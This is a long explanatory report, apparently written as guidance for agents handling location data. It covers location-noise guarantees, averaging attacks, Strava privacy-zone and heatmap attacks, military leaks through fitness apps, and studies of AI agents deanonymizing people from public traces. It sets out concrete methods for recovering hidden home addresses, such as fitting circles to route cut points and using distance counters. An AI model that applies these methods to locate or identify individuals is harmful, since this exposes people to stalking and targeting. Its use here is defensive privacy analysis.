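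Krumm found the necessary amounts by trial, against four particular methods, and a better method might need more. Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Geo-Indistinguishability*, proposed a guarantee that does not depend on the observer's method or prior knowledge. It limits how strongly a published point can favour one possible true place over another:

P(published point | true place A) ≤ e^(ε × d) × P(same published point | true place B)

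Here d is the distance between A and B, and ε sets the strength of the protection, with a smaller ε giving more privacy. When A and B are close together, the limit is tight, so it is hard to tell from the published point which is the true location. When they are far apart, the limit is loose, because a service would be useless if it couldn't distinguish a user in Paris from one in London.

A user chooses a privacy level for a given radius, and ε is the level divided by the radius. In the paper's main example, someone at a café in Paris wants a list of restaurants and chooses a level of ln 4 within 200 metres, so ε is ln 4 / 200, or about 0.0069 per metre. Since e^(ln 4) is 4, a published point can be at most four times as likely to come from one place as from another up to 200 metres away. An observer who starts out thinking two such places equally likely can become at most 80 per cent sure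 of either one. For places a kilometre apart the limit is 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, which is hardly any protection.

Andrés and colleagues meet this guarantee with planar Laplace noise. A program picks a direction at random, with all directions equally likely, and then a distance r from a distribution with this density:

ε² × r × e^(−εr)

The mean distance is 2/ε, or about 290 metres in the Paris example. Three quarters of the published points fall within 390 metres of the true place, and 95 per cent within 690 metres.

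The phone can still find restaurants within 300 metres by asking for all those within 990 metres of the false point and discarding the ones too far from the true position. This wider search covers the whole 300-metre area at least 95 per cent of the time and uses roughly 318 KB of extra data in Paris. An agent could filter search results in the same way, but it must set the search radius before drawing the noise, because a radius adjusted to each draw would reveal how far the point had moved.

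The guarantee concerns distances, so population density matters here as much as it does for rounding. A circle with a radius of 690 metres holds about 3,000 people in the city district from the earlier example, but only three in open country. *Constructing elastic distinguishability metrics for location privacy* (Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Stronati, 2015) raises the same objection and proposes adding more noise where there are fewer people nearby to hide among.

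Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González (2017), in *Is Geo-Indistinguishability What You Are Looking for?*, argue that later work often relied on the guarantee without asking what its numbers meant. They express it as the error an observer would make and find a worse trade-off between privacy and usefulness than the literature implied. Other kinds of noise give the observer a larger average error. Their criticism is fair. In the Paris example, 80 per cent certainty about which of two buildings someone is in may be more than that person meant to allow.

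### Noise drawn afresh averages out

The full guarantee applies to a single published point. Andrés and colleagues show that if a program publishes the same place n times with independent noise, ε becomes nε. In the Paris example, publishing a place three times raises the limit for two places 200 metres apart from 4:1 to 64:1.

An observer can exploit this simply by averaging the points. The noise favours no direction, so the errors tend to cancel. The mean squared distance of a single draw from the true place is 6/ε², and averaging n draws divides it by n, which gives:

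root-mean-square error = √6 / (ε × √n)

This comes to about 350 metres for one draw, 71 metres for 25 draws and 35 metres for 100. A home sensor that sent a newly randomised location every hour would reach 100 draws in just over four days. Its owner would then have roughly as much protection as if the sensor had sent a coordinate with three decimal places.

*Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2023) calls this an "averaging attack" and notes that systems built for Google Chrome and Windows 10 counter it with memoization, drawing the noisy answer once and reusing it. *RAPPOR* (2014), the paper on the Chrome system, warns that memoization is fully effective only if the true value stays the same or its changes are unrelated to one another.

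A station that stays in one place meets that condition. An agent that adds noise to a home receiver's location should therefore draw one displaced point, save it with the user's settings, and enter the same point on every site. If the agent draws a new point for each of four sites, anyone who averages the four markers halves the typical error to about 175 metres. Drawing a new point whenever the user asks the agent to reinstall the software might do the same damage over time.

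Storing one noise draw is not enough for a moving phone, because its true location keeps changing and returning to the same few places. When Mishra and colleagues added noise with a 1 km privacy radius to every point of their Japanese traces, the city was still recognisable as Nagoya. Estimates of people's homes became only somewhat less accurate, because repeated visits still revealed them. Across the defences they tested, settings strong enough to provide real privacy ruined the data for analysis.

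Chatzikokolakis and colleagues suggest a "fence" around places such as home and work. Every point inside the fence produces noisy reports in the same way, so an observer who collects enough of them can learn where the fence is but not where the person lives inside it. Rounding offers similar protection because every place in a cell rounds to the same value, however many times a tool requests the location. But if a home is near the edge of a cell, small GPS errors can push the reading back and forth between two cells, which reveals that the home is close to the line. An agent can avoid this by storing the rounded value too.

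### What language models have changed about the lookup

In Krumm's 2007 study, a correct home estimate often failed to identify the driver because the directory had no matching entry. Krumm's best methods named about 5 per cent of the drivers, while the AI agents that Thees and colleagues tested named 18 of 43 volunteers in Switzerland, or 42 per cent. The agents' rate was higher partly because public sources could identify 58 per cent of the Swiss volunteers, against 33 per cent of Krumm's drivers. The agents also named 72 per cent of the people who could be identified, against 16 per cent for Krumm's methods. Thees and colleagues compare their 72 per cent with Krumm's 5 per cent, but Krumm's figure also counts the drivers whom the directory could not identify.

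The first increase reflects how much more information about people is now online. Of the 43 volunteers, 33 appeared by name on a company's website and 19 were in a public residential register. The second increase is harder to attribute to the agents alone, because simulated positions may be easier to work with than a car's GPS log and the two samples come from different countries. The lookup is clearly no longer the obstacle it was, but the comparison doesn't show that language models made the attack eight times as effective.

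Unlike Krumm's methods, the agents could also usually tell when they had no way to identify someone. They named nobody in 15 of the 16 cases where public sources could identify neither the person nor the household, and 18 of the 19 names they gave were correct. An attacker with such a list has much less checking to do than one with 172 guesses of which nine are right.

Research on text has had similar results. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, removed direct identifiers from 338 profiles on the forum Hacker News whose owners had linked them to their real names. An agent with web search identified 226 of the owners, or 67 per cent, and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These profiles were easier to identify than most, because their owners had never tried to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues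 argue that language models use the same clues as a skilled investigator but have lowered the cost of using them.

Search histories show this change in effort. In 2006 a reporter identified one user from search logs that the internet company AOL had released with numbers in place of names. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tested a web-enabled agent on the same logs, using only long histories that contained signs of location and leaving out those in which users had openly identified themselves. The agent still arrived at specific identities that the researchers could support with public evidence.

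The most recent of these measurements, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), used 822 synthetic interviews written from public information about real people. The five strongest of 15 model configurations identified 47 to 48 per cent of these people. Two of the five used open-weight models, which people can run on their own hardware, where no provider can monitor or block the requests. All the people in the study had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, so the rate would be lower for people with little online presence.

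Wen and Li also found that the models' confidence ratings were a good guide to which names were correct. Across six configurations with web search, 18 to 45 per cent of all the names offered were correct, compared with 89 to 97 per cent of those rated high or very high confidence. Telling the models to respect privacy reduced correct identifications from 75 to 22 per cent in one test. But in 37 per cent of the responses that withheld a name, the model had retrieved it during its search, so the name could still be in the agent's logs.

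Publishers of location data can therefore no longer assume that an attacker who finds the correct home address will be unable to find a name. Large apartment buildings still offer some protection, as they did in 2007, but for someone in a detached house the address may be enough to identify them. Krumm counted addresses instead of names only because the directory was poor, but counting addresses now looks like the better way to test a defence.

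## Strava privacy zones and heatmap: recovering a hidden home

Fitness apps try to hide a user's home by deleting the part of a route nearest to it. Strava, one of the largest, had more than 150 million users by mid-2025 (Ioannou, Aktypi and Athanasopoulos, *From Options to Action*, 2026). Users record runs and rides by GPS and share them with followers or with everyone, and many of the routes begin and end at the user's front door. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, warns that Strava shares location by default and that users must switch on privacy zones themselves.

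To set up a privacy zone, the user enters an address and chooses a radius. If an activity starts inside the zone, other people see the route only from the point where it first leaves the zone. If it ends inside, they see the route only up to the point where it last enters. The owner still sees the whole route, and other people see no sign that part of it is missing.

### Why the cut reveals the circle

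Strava originally centred each zone exactly on the protected address, so it cut every route from home at the same distance from the front door. Someone who runs north one day, east the next and south the day after leaves three cut points on the map, and only one place is equally far from all three. A cut point (x, y) on a circle with centre (a, b) and radius r satisfies:

(x − a)² + (y − b)² = r²

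Three points where the privacy zone cuts off recorded routes are enough to find the circle's center (a, b) and radius r. Strava made this easier by offering only five radii, from an eighth to five eighths of a mile, so an observer could try each one.

For *Analysis of Privacy Protections in Fitness Tracking Social Networks* (2018), Hassan, Hussain and Bates collected 21 million public activities that nearly three million Strava users recorded in May 2016. About 430,000 of these users had a privacy zone on at least one activity. The researchers' program calculated the possible circles for each pair of points where a zone cut off a route, then chose the circle that fit the most points. It found a protected place for 84 per cent of users with zones, and for 95.1 per cent of those with at least three activities cut by a zone.

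The 84 per cent figure is probably too high as a share of all users with a privacy zone. The program never found a hidden location from just one activity, and by the paper's counts about a fifth of these users had only one. The figure makes sense as a share of users with two or more activities, which would put the success rate for all zone users at about two thirds.

Hassan and colleagues had no real addresses to check these answers against, so the percentages measure only how often enough points agreed on one circle. To test accuracy, they drew artificial zones around places where 2.5 million other users repeatedly started or finished activities. The program found the correct centre for 96.6 per cent of these zones, so most of its answers for real zones were probably right too.

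With artificial zones, the attack's success rate fell from 99 per cent at an eighth of a mile to 46 per cent at five eighths. Hassan and colleagues found that this happened only because most activities were entirely inside the largest zones, which left runners who chose them with little to share.

They also tested two changes to the zone itself. One hides a random extra length of each route beyond the zone's edge. With a quarter-mile zone, hiding up to 40 extra metres lowered the attack's success rate from 96 to 32 per cent. The other moves the centre of the zone away from the home, as Krumm did with the circles in the driving study. But routes often point towards home as they cross the edge, so extending the visible routes inwards in a straight line located 36 to 45 per cent of the protected places to within 50 metres. Random guesses would have located at most 6 per cent.

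Strava and a smaller app, Map My Tracks, adopted the shifted centre after Hassan and colleagues disclosed the problem. Garmin Connect, the app for Garmin's sports watches, began to vary the cut from one activity to the next.

### A distance that still counts the hidden part

Four years later, Dhondt, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Run a Day Won't Keep the Hacker Away* that shifting the centre had left a larger leak. Strava hid part of the route but still counted it in the distance. In the paper's example, only 1.50 km of a 1.86 km run is visible. The distance counter is already at 0.16 km at the first visible point, and 0.20 km remains after the last. The runner therefore started 160 metres by street from the first visible point and finished 200 metres by street from the last.

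Few places inside a zone are exactly 160 metres by street from a given corner. A second route that leaves the zone in another direction rules out most of them, and the place that best fits all the distances is usually the home. The attack uses a street map and data that the app sends to any user.

Dhondt and colleagues collected 1.4 million activities from 4,000 Strava users. They simulated privacy zones with shifted centres around 4,689 places where users who had hidden nothing repeatedly started or finished activities. The table adds the number of people who would live inside each zone at the two population densities used earlier, 2,000 and 2 people per km².

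| Zone radius | Residents, city district | Residents, open country | Zones defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 250 | fewer than 1 | 85% |
| 1,000 m | 6,300 | 6 | 55% |
| 1,600 m | 16,000 | 16 | 39% |

For privacy zones with a 200-metre radius, the median error in locating the home was 15 metres, which usually means the right house or the one next door. About two thirds of the real zones in the data had a radius of 400 metres or less.

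The success rates somewhat overstate how well an attacker would do. The program reran each estimate 1,000 times on resampled activities, and the researchers counted a success if any of the resulting guesses was within 23 metres of the true place. This makes little difference for the smallest zones, which typically produced ten different guesses on a street map with a point every three metres. It matters more for large zones, where the guesses spread out. Every simulated home also had at least 15 recorded starts or finishes nearby, so someone who uploads a run once a month is harder to find than the table suggests. People who set a zone may also be more careful about where they press start.

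Larger zones give real protection against this attack, but not against the earlier one. They contain more places at the same distance from the edge, and people are less likely to take the shortest way home across a larger area. Dense street networks help for the same reasons, so a house among sparse rural roads has the weakest protection. The spread of directions in which someone leaves home matters more than the number of activities, so a hundred runs along the same road give an observer little more information than a few do.

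Publishing only the total distance does little to protect the home. If a ride starts at home and ends somewhere else, the total minus the visible length gives the hidden length. Dhondt and colleagues found almost the same success rates with totals alone. Five of the six apps they examined exposed enough data for at least this version of the attack. The exception, Relive, removes the hidden stretch before it uploads the activity.

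### Six repairs and their costs

Dhondt and colleagues considered six countermeasures, using a 400-metre zone for the measurements.

| Change | Effect on the attack | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Round the published distances | Small steps already help a lot; steps of about 500 m defeat it | Distances and pace become too coarse to compare |
| Add random noise to the distances | No fall in the success rate | Every distance is slightly wrong |
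| Shift the reported start and finish | No fall in the success rate | Endpoints no longer match the run |
| Leave the hidden part out of the distance | Leaves only a random guess | Runners get credit for less than they ran |
| Enlarge the zone | Lowers success gradually | Short activities may disappear entirely |
| Use irregular zones or vary the cut | Makes the zone harder to find, but the distances still work | Little |

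Noise averages out over many activities, as it did on the driving traces. Dhondt and colleagues prefer rounding, but leaving the hidden part out of the public distance seems better for anyone who cares more about keeping their address private than about leaderboards. The owner could still see the full distance.

Strava lets users regenerate a privacy zone, but doing so can make the home easier to locate. Regenerating moves the zone's edge and cuts the routes at new points, so an observer who saved the old version has two sets of cut points and distances for the same home. An agent should therefore leave an existing zone alone unless the user has moved or wants a larger one.

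Strava responded to the study by saying that no leaks or attacks had been connected to the research and inviting the researchers to go through their conclusions together, HSToday reported. The researchers said the problem remained largely unresolved after they contacted the companies, according to SoS-VO's *Popular Fitness Apps Leak Location Data Even When Users Set Privacy Zones*. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues recommended leaving the hidden part out of the published distance, because the mismatch between that distance and the visible route let them detect which activities had a zone. Ioannou and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that any logged-in Strava user can view the accumulated distance at each GPS point. The attack still works if that distance includes the hidden part.

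The same failure can occur wherever a tool hides a location but publishes something calculated from it. Dhondt and colleagues cite studies of dating and messaging apps that showed users only their distance from each other. Someone who measures that distance from three known places can work out a user's position, and one group of researchers located people to within 25 metres this way. An observer with some idea of where a runner might have been can also identify the borough or city from a list of elevations alone.

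An agent that rounds the coordinates of a home receiver therefore has to look at the other fields too. A station name taken from the street undoes the rounding. An exact antenna height above sea level may narrow the area in hilly country, and a published distance to a neighbouring station puts the home on a circle around that station. Before saving the form, the agent can check whether any other value would change if the user lived a few streets away.

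### A heatmap line that ends at one house

Strava also publishes a global heatmap, which shows busy paths as bright lines without any names. Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018), written when the map was drawing attention to military bases, pointed out that the lines included routes only one person had used.

Childs, Nolting and Das, in *Heat Marks the Spot* (2023), tested whether such lines could reveal where someone lives. They captured heatmap images across Arkansas, Ohio and North Carolina and used software to find places where a line left the road and ended at a house. This gave 143,799 candidate points. Separately, they collected Strava accounts that listed a home city in these states and searched the public voter rolls for each person. They kept only the accounts that matched exactly one voter, which left 11,165 people with a known address.

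Of these people, 31.7 per cent lived within 100 metres of a candidate point. Among those with at least the group's average of 308 activities, the share was 37.5 per cent. Private accounts can contribute to the heatmap too, so making a profile private doesn't prevent this.

A radius of 100 metres is wide for a claim about home addresses, since it takes in about 60 people in the city district described earlier. Childs and colleagues checked 20 matches by hand and found a clear line to the house in 17. Of the other three users, one lived near a trail, one had a neighbour who produced the line, and one had a line too faint to see. If 85 per cent of all matches are sound, the share of users whose homes show up falls from 31.7 to about 27 per cent. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 20 to 30 per cent.

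The paper doesn't report how many matches would occur by chance. Circles of 100 metres around the candidate points would cover about 4,500 km² if none overlapped, or 1.2 per cent of the land in the three states. If homes and points were scattered at random, about one user in 80 would match by chance. But both cluster in towns and suburbs. If they all fell within a tenth of the land, about 12 per cent of users would match by chance, more than a third of the reported figure. A better test would be to count how many voters on the same streets who don't use Strava live near a candidate point. The hand check suggests that most matches are real, but it can't replace that comparison.

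A match also does not identify anyone, because the heatmap does not link lines to accounts. The study found an average of 225 candidate points in each of its 638 cities. An attacker looking for a particular person would have to check the points in that person's city. Someone willing to visit 20 places could do this in only 262 of the cities, because the others had either more than 20 points or none. Even in those 262, the search would fail 62.5 per cent of the time for a user of average activity.

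The sample further weakens the result. A search of the voter roll by name and city would return the address of everyone in it, so an attacker with the roll would not need the heatmap. The attack matters most for people who are missing from such registers or share a name with other voters, and the study had to exclude them. The danger is real for a very active user who is the only runner in a small town. Childs and colleagues confirmed three such cases by hand.

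### How many people a total needs

In June 2023 Strava responded that the heatmap shows no activity "unless multiple people have completed an activity in a given area". Both road.cc and Canadian Cycling Magazine's *[Updated] Strava Heatmaps might be giving away more information than you think* (2023) published the statement, which does not specify how many people are required or how large the area is.

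If a minimum-user rule applies to a whole neighbourhood, a dozen runners on the main street could satisfy it even when only one of them uses a particular driveway. Childs and colleagues propose a minimum number of users for each path, which would remove the driveway and keep the street. A minimum of two would still fail for a couple who both use the app. They also suggest deleting everything between a house and the nearest road, since nobody planning a run needs it.

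Strava applies a stricter-sounding rule to Metro, the data it provides to city planners. Strava says Metro counts must meet specific usage thresholds, and it tells planners who see no data for a period to choose a longer one. Planners therefore lose some detail on quiet roads.

Tools often describe a data-sharing option as "anonymous" or "aggregated", but an agent can't tell from the label how many people each total covers. If a town has only one air sensor, the town's average is that sensor's reading. For a user in a remote place, the agent should treat an aggregate as the user's own data unless the tool states a minimum count.

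### Strava's settings in 2026

Since 2021, Strava has offered three ways to hide part or all of a map. Only one of them, the zone around an address, applies to activities already on the site, according to the company's description published by Endurance.biz. An agent that instead chooses to hide the start and end of every activity, which sounds like broader protection, would leave old routes unchanged. Ioannou and colleagues list zone radii from 200 to 1,600 metres in steps of 200.

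| Setting | Applies to past activities | Keeps data off the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Hide start and end near a chosen address | Yes | Unclear |
| Hide start and end wherever they are | No | Unclear |
| Hide the whole map | No | Yes |
| Set an activity's visibility to "Only You" | Yes, with a separate editing tool | Yes |
| Turn off Aggregated Data Usage | Yes | Yes |

The two "unclear" entries reflect conflicting statements from Strava. In August 2022, Strava announced that data from hidden zones "will now be used in de-identified aggregated data" if the activity is visible to followers or to everyone. Childs and colleagues quote this announcement and recommend applying the zones to the heatmap. Less than a year later, road.cc reported that Strava had said areas hidden with the map controls are also hidden from the heatmap. Strava may have changed its practice, or one of the descriptions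 may be wrong.

The current privacy policy does not make clear whether privacy zones apply to the heatmap. ConductAtlas' *Strava Privacy Policy* gives the policy's last update as 24 March 2026, and the clause it quotes says only that Strava may use activities to generate the heatmap and features such as "Start Points". It is safer to assume that a privacy zone does not cover the heatmap, so a user who wants both protections should set the zone and also turn off Aggregated Data Usage.

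Ioannou and colleagues found privacy zones on 14.5 per cent of the Strava activities they sampled, and Hassan and colleagues had found that a similar share of users had zones in 2016. Ioannou's sample came from the leaderboards of popular routes, so it probably overrepresents people who want others to see their times. In a survey of 182 fitness-app users, people's reasons for leaving privacy features off included that they didn't know about them, saw no need for them or had trouble with the settings. An agent could help with most of this by finding the menus and explaining what each option leaves exposed.

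No setting fully removes the risk from the recording itself, which begins wherever the user presses start. Canadian Cycling Magazine's *How to stay safe on Strava* advises riders to wait a few blocks before starting an activity. Strava then never receives the stretch nearest the home, so neither the distance counter nor the heatmap can expose it. A rider who always starts at the same corner still publishes that corner, which is a much greater risk at the end of a lane with one house than on a busy street.

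## Fitness posts from warships and bases: when a rough position is enough

The Strava heatmap that can lead to a runner's front door first caused alarm because it showed exercise routes around military bases. Strava released the map in November 2017, but the danger went unnoticed until January 2018, according to DFRLab's *Data and Defense*. Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, then noticed that the map outlined US bases in war zones. The bases stood out because the only people there likely to wear an expensive fitness tracker were soldiers and aid workers, as Fortune (2018) explained. In a European city, so many people record their exercise that one group's routes disappear among the rest.

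Accounts differ on how much of this was secret. SBS reported that every base on the map was already public knowledge, while later reports say it revealed an unknown American base in Niger. Even at well-known bases, the map showed which routes people used and how often. Some lines continued outside the fence, which could have helped someone plan an ambush.

In 2026 journalists found similar leaks in individual users' posts, the most instructive of which recorded a single run at sea. These posts show a profile and a time as well as a route.

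### A run on the deck

On 13 March 2026, a French naval officer aboard either the aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle or one of its escorts ran about 7 km on deck and posted the run to a public Strava profile. Le Monde used the post to locate the carrier, France's only one, about 100 km off the Turkish coast, according to Task & Purpose's *French sailor goes running, reveals flagship’s location via fitness app* (2026). The5krunner's *Strava* (2026) reports that the run was online within minutes of ending, and that a satellite image taken about 90 minutes later shows the ships.

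France had announced the deployment, and the group's commander briefed reporters by video from the carrier on the day of the run, Newsday (2026) reported. The post also revealed the ship's exact position while it was still current.

If Strava had rounded the coordinates to 0.1 degrees before publishing them, a post near Cyprus would have fallen in a cell of about 11 km by 9 km, with the true position no more than about 7 km from the centre. A ship 261 metres long would be easy to find in a satellite image of that area. The rounded post would still show somebody running in open sea, which points to a large ship. De Ruiter reports in *Strava fitness app reportedly reveals location of France aircraft carrier at sea* that the same profile had recorded runs in Copenhagen in late February, when the carrier was at anchor across the bridge in Malmö. Rounding would not have hidden that link to the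 carrier either.

A runner's post can reveal the carrier's position even if the runner could be any of its crew of about 2,000. By the measure used for homes, an anonymity set that large hides the runner well. But it protects only facts that differ between its members, and they all share the ship's location, which is what an enemy wants to find.

Time matters much more. The carrier can travel 1,000 km a day, according to heise online's *Iran War*, or about 42 km in an hour. An old position therefore leaves this much uncertainty:

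radius ≈ rounding error + speed × age of the position

| What the app publishes | The carrier could be | A home could be |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position, at once | at that point | at that point |
| Position rounded to 0.1°, at once | within 7 km | within 7 km |
| Exact position, one hour late | within 42 km | at that point |
| Exact position, one day late | within 1,000 km | at that point |

Rounding coordinates to 0.1 degrees moves a ship's reported position by no more than the distance it could sail in ten minutes. Waiting a day before posting could make even exact coordinates useless for finding the ship. These are upper limits, since a carrier patrolling a small area may be close to where it was the day before.

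Delaying a post can protect a warship, but it does nothing for a home, because the house will still be there next year. Rounding the position, which does little to hide a warship, works better for a home. Rounding to 0.1 degrees puts the house in a cell of about 100 km², with some 200,000 residents at the city density used earlier.

One person's account can contain some secrets that only a precise position exposes and others that a rough position is enough to reveal. In August 2026 reporters at the Dutch newspaper Volkskrant used cycling and running routes on a public Strava account to find the home of the head of the country's military intelligence service. They also learned when and where the account's owner went on holiday, according to DutchNews.nl's *Military intelligence chief exposed his home address on Strava* (2026). Rounding the coordinates to one decimal place would have hidden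 the house but still revealed the holidays.

A rough position can also expose ordinary users when they travel. If a user uploads a travel post the same day, naming only a foreign city, anyone who knows their address can infer that the house may be empty. An agent choosing a location setting should therefore ask whether the user needs to hide an address or their presence somewhere at a certain time. Rounding coordinates to fewer decimals protects the address, but to hide the user's presence, the agent has to delay the post or leave it out.

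### Bases that are already on the map

In April 2026 the i Paper, a British newspaper, counted people who had recorded exercise inside secure UK military sites since January. GB News' *‘Beggars belief!’ Over 500 British troops expose their locations* (2026) gives the total as 519, which includes contractors and other associates as well as troops. About 110 of them had run at Faslane, the Scottish base for Britain's nuclear-armed submarines. One route pointed to the submarine the runner worked on, according to Layton's *UK military base locations leaked through running app*.

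The Ministry of Defence replied that it did not consider fitness apps an operational threat and that the locations of its bases were already public. The locations are public, but the ministry did not address the list of people who work there. The5krunner's *Strava Exposes 519 UK Military Personnel at Nuclear Bases* (2026) reports that a senior source at Northwood, the UK military's command headquarters, called the data "damn good intelligence for the enemy" and warned of blackmail. To find out who works at Faslane, an observer needs location data only precise enough to tell the base from the nearest town.

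The timing of posts can reveal sensitive information without any coordinates. Sébastien Bourdon and Antoine Schirer, the reporters behind Le Monde's investigations, noticed that some Strava users at a French nuclear submarine base posted nothing for two months at a time. They suspected that these users were submarine crew on patrol, and the users' own posts supported this, according to GIJN's *Running Into Open Secrets*. Rounding every route to the nearest degree would not have hidden the gaps.

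Bourdon also told GIJN that the reporters' approach often fails because it relies on isolated places where hardly anyone else runs. He did not expect it to work on far-right activists, who mostly live in neighbourhoods with many other runners. Coarsening can therefore help staff at a site beside a large town, where a run with a rounded location might belong to any resident, but it does little for people at a remote base or on a ship.

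### Exposure is not proof of targeting

On 12 August 2026 Sky News reported that more than 1,300 Strava users had logged workouts at US military sites in the Middle East. Iran later attacked many of these sites. Slayton (2026), in *US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava*, describes two of the cases. At an air base in Jordan, troops stopped posting runs in March and started again in April, mostly around their barracks. In July an attack on the base's housing killed three soldiers. After Iran attacked the base in Bahrain in the first hours of the war, a Navy contractor moved to a hotel, which Iran struck a few days later.

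The posts could have told Iran where these people slept. A special-operations expert went further and said that Iran was "almost certainly" using Strava to follow US movements, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *跑步APP泄露基地机密？* (2026). But the order of events can't establish this, because Iran had other ways to learn the same things:

- **Public maps.** Google Maps and similar services label accommodation, gyms and headquarters on US bases in the region, the investigative group Bellingcat found. Crowe (2026), in *Online Maps Reveal Sensitive Information on U.S. Military Bases*, quotes the finding, along with reports that Russia supplied satellite images.
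- **Phone networks.** Iran reportedly located hotels that housed US personnel and contractors through SS7, the system that phone networks use to exchange call and roaming information, according to the think tank FDD (2026). This could account for the Bahrain hotel without any fitness post.
- **Advertising data.** US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, said it had received "multiple threat reports" about adversaries using commercial location data, as Satter (2026), in *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says*, reported.
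- **Troops' own videos.** In July the head of Central Command warned that Iran was using phone footage to judge its strikes and choose targets.

The newest claim is that Iran combined fitness apps, social media and online advertising data with satellite imagery to pick targets. According to the forum post *How Iran may have used fitness apps, social media & online ads* (2026), the Los Angeles Times reported this on 14 November, citing security experts and the US military. A US official has denied that location tracking played a major role in the attacks, and L'Orient Today notes that no case directly links phone tracking to an Iranian strike on US troops.

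Chance also explains some of the overlap. Iran attacked many bases, and people had posted from many of them, so some strikes would land near a recent run even if nobody in Iran had used Strava. To show that Iran relied on the app, we would need Iranian records or a comparison showing that Iran hit buildings with fitness posts more often than similar buildings without them. Iran's use of Strava is plausible, but these cases don't prove it. An armed force still has reason to stop the posts, because it can't wait for its enemy's records before acting.

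### Polarsteps: what the server sent and the app did not show

Polarsteps is a travel app with more than 23 million users that records their journeys and maps them with their photos. In September 2026 the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money reported that it had collected 1 billion GPS locations from nearly 2 million trips through the app's API, along with 230 million photos and videos. The reporters traced the movements of more than 30 service members. They were following a tip from a French security specialist, who had found that the server returned much more data than the app showed ordinary users, according to The Brussels Times' *Sensitive data on Belgian military personnel exposed for months* (2026).

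The reporters found dozens of home addresses in the extra data by using the exact positions saved in users' photos, such as a picture of packed suitcases taken before a trip. They worked out many more from the places where people returned each night. DutchNews.nl's *Amsterdam travel app leaked users’ personal data for months* (2026) adds that Polarsteps did not mention these photo locations in its privacy policy. They were also missing from the file the company supplied when Follow the Money asked for its own records.

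An app draws its map from the server's reply, which may hold exact coordinates where the screen shows only a town's name, and may include times or photo data that the app never displays. An agent that changes a privacy setting and sees the marker disappear from the map has checked what the app displays, but not what the server sends. The user's own data export can also be incomplete, as the Polarsteps case shows.

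The fitness app Polar had a similar fault in 2018. Bellingcat and the Dutch platform De Correspondent found the names and home addresses of 6,460 users who appeared to work at about 200 sensitive sites. WeLiveSecurity (2018) reported that, because of an oversight in the app, they could also identify most users with private profiles.

Polarsteps (2026) disputes the word "leak", saying that the reporters saw only public trips and trips on accounts that accept any follower, a setting it says a "tiny fraction" of users choose. DutchNews.nl reports that more than a million of the trips were for followers only. Both claims can be true. If one per cent of the 23 million users chose that setting, those 230,000 people would need only four or five trips each to make a million.

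Polarsteps is right that nobody broke a password, but someone who publishes a holiday album has not knowingly published their home address. The company's statement also doesn't mention the photo coordinates. Polarsteps admits that its limits on bulk requests were too weak, and it fixed a flaw that could have let someone keep access to a trip after its owner stopped sharing it publicly.

An agent can avoid relying on such repairs by coarsening a location before the upload, just as the fitness app Relive removes the hidden stretch of a route. It can remove the location data stored in photos at the same step. After the upload, it can request the user's entry while signed out and read the whole response, including any fields the map doesn't show.

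### Why rules and defaults have not ended the leaks

Armed forces have mostly responded with rules for individuals. In 2018 the Pentagon banned GPS functions on phones, watches and fitness bands in combat zones, as ASIS International notes. Central Command issued further guidance in December 2025, telling troops to switch off location services when they didn't need them, and imposed its strictest level of restrictions when the war with Iran began. The French military said the officer's run broke current guidelines and that commanders limit connected devices according to the threat.

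The Dutch defence ministry blocked fitness apps on its work phones after the Polar case, according to Liberties' *Dutch Defense Ministry Bans Fitness Apps for Soldiers After Data Leak*. In 2024 reporters still found two Dutch soldiers jogging at an air base in Romania, NL Times reported. The ministry is now adding Polarsteps to its banned apps for staff devices, but it plans only a warning for personal phones. This leaves a gap for personal devices, since people tend to run with their own watches.

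A rule is weak protection for a group's secret when one person breaking the rule can reveal the secret. Suppose each of the carrier's 2,000 crew members has a 99.9 per cent chance of obeying the rule throughout a deployment, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person breaks it is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86 per cent. Real compliance seems to be much lower. Kis reports in *Strava Tracks 18,000 French Military Personnel* that Le Monde identified 18,599 Strava users around some 100 French military sites, and that only about 7 per cent of the profiles were private after a year of monitoring. People with private profiles were harder to find, so the figure doesn't measure the share of the whole force that takes precautions, but it does suggest that few people with exposed profiles change them.

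Strava told Sky News that it expects "people working in sensitive professions to leverage the controls available to them." Bourdon says the controls are good and easy to reach, but that most of the people the reporters were looking for didn't use them. Strava shares location by default, so a sailor who never opens the settings publishes every run. The Dutch intelligence chief had deleted the app but forgotten the profile, and reminders about settings don't help people who think their account is gone.

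Strava can't easily fix this by hiding sensitive places, because it would need a list of them, and a blank patch on a busy map would attract attention. A private default would have hidden the officer's run without anyone telling Strava where the carrier was. Polarsteps already makes new trips visible only to followers, which protects people who don't change the setting. It has now also reset every profile to require the owner's approval for each new follower, even if the owner had chosen otherwise.

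## Amateur radio maps and the call sign that leads to an address

Amateur radio operators, or hams, must identify themselves on the air with a call sign, a short code that a government assigns to one licence holder. They can't use a made-up name instead, as people who post their runs on a fitness app can. In many countries a public register or directory links the call sign to a name, and in some it also gives a home address.

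Many amateur radio operators run software that reports every signal it receives to a public map, with the call signs and locations of both stations. Other operators use the maps to see how far radio signals are currently travelling. An agent installing the software enters the user's call sign and location during setup. The call sign already identifies the user, and the agent has to decide how precise the location should be.

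### Grid locators

Hams usually give their location as a Maidenhead grid locator. The system is named after the English town where a working group chose it in 1980, according to W5SC's *Understanding Maidenhead Grid Squares in Amateur Radio*. Some radio contests award a point for each kilometre between two stations, so operators needed a short way to tell each other where they were.

The first two letters of a locator identify one of 324 fields, each 20 degrees of longitude wide and 10 degrees of latitude high. The next two digits identify one of 100 squares within the field, the next two letters identify one of 576 cells within the square, and another two digits identify one of 100 subdivisions of that cell.

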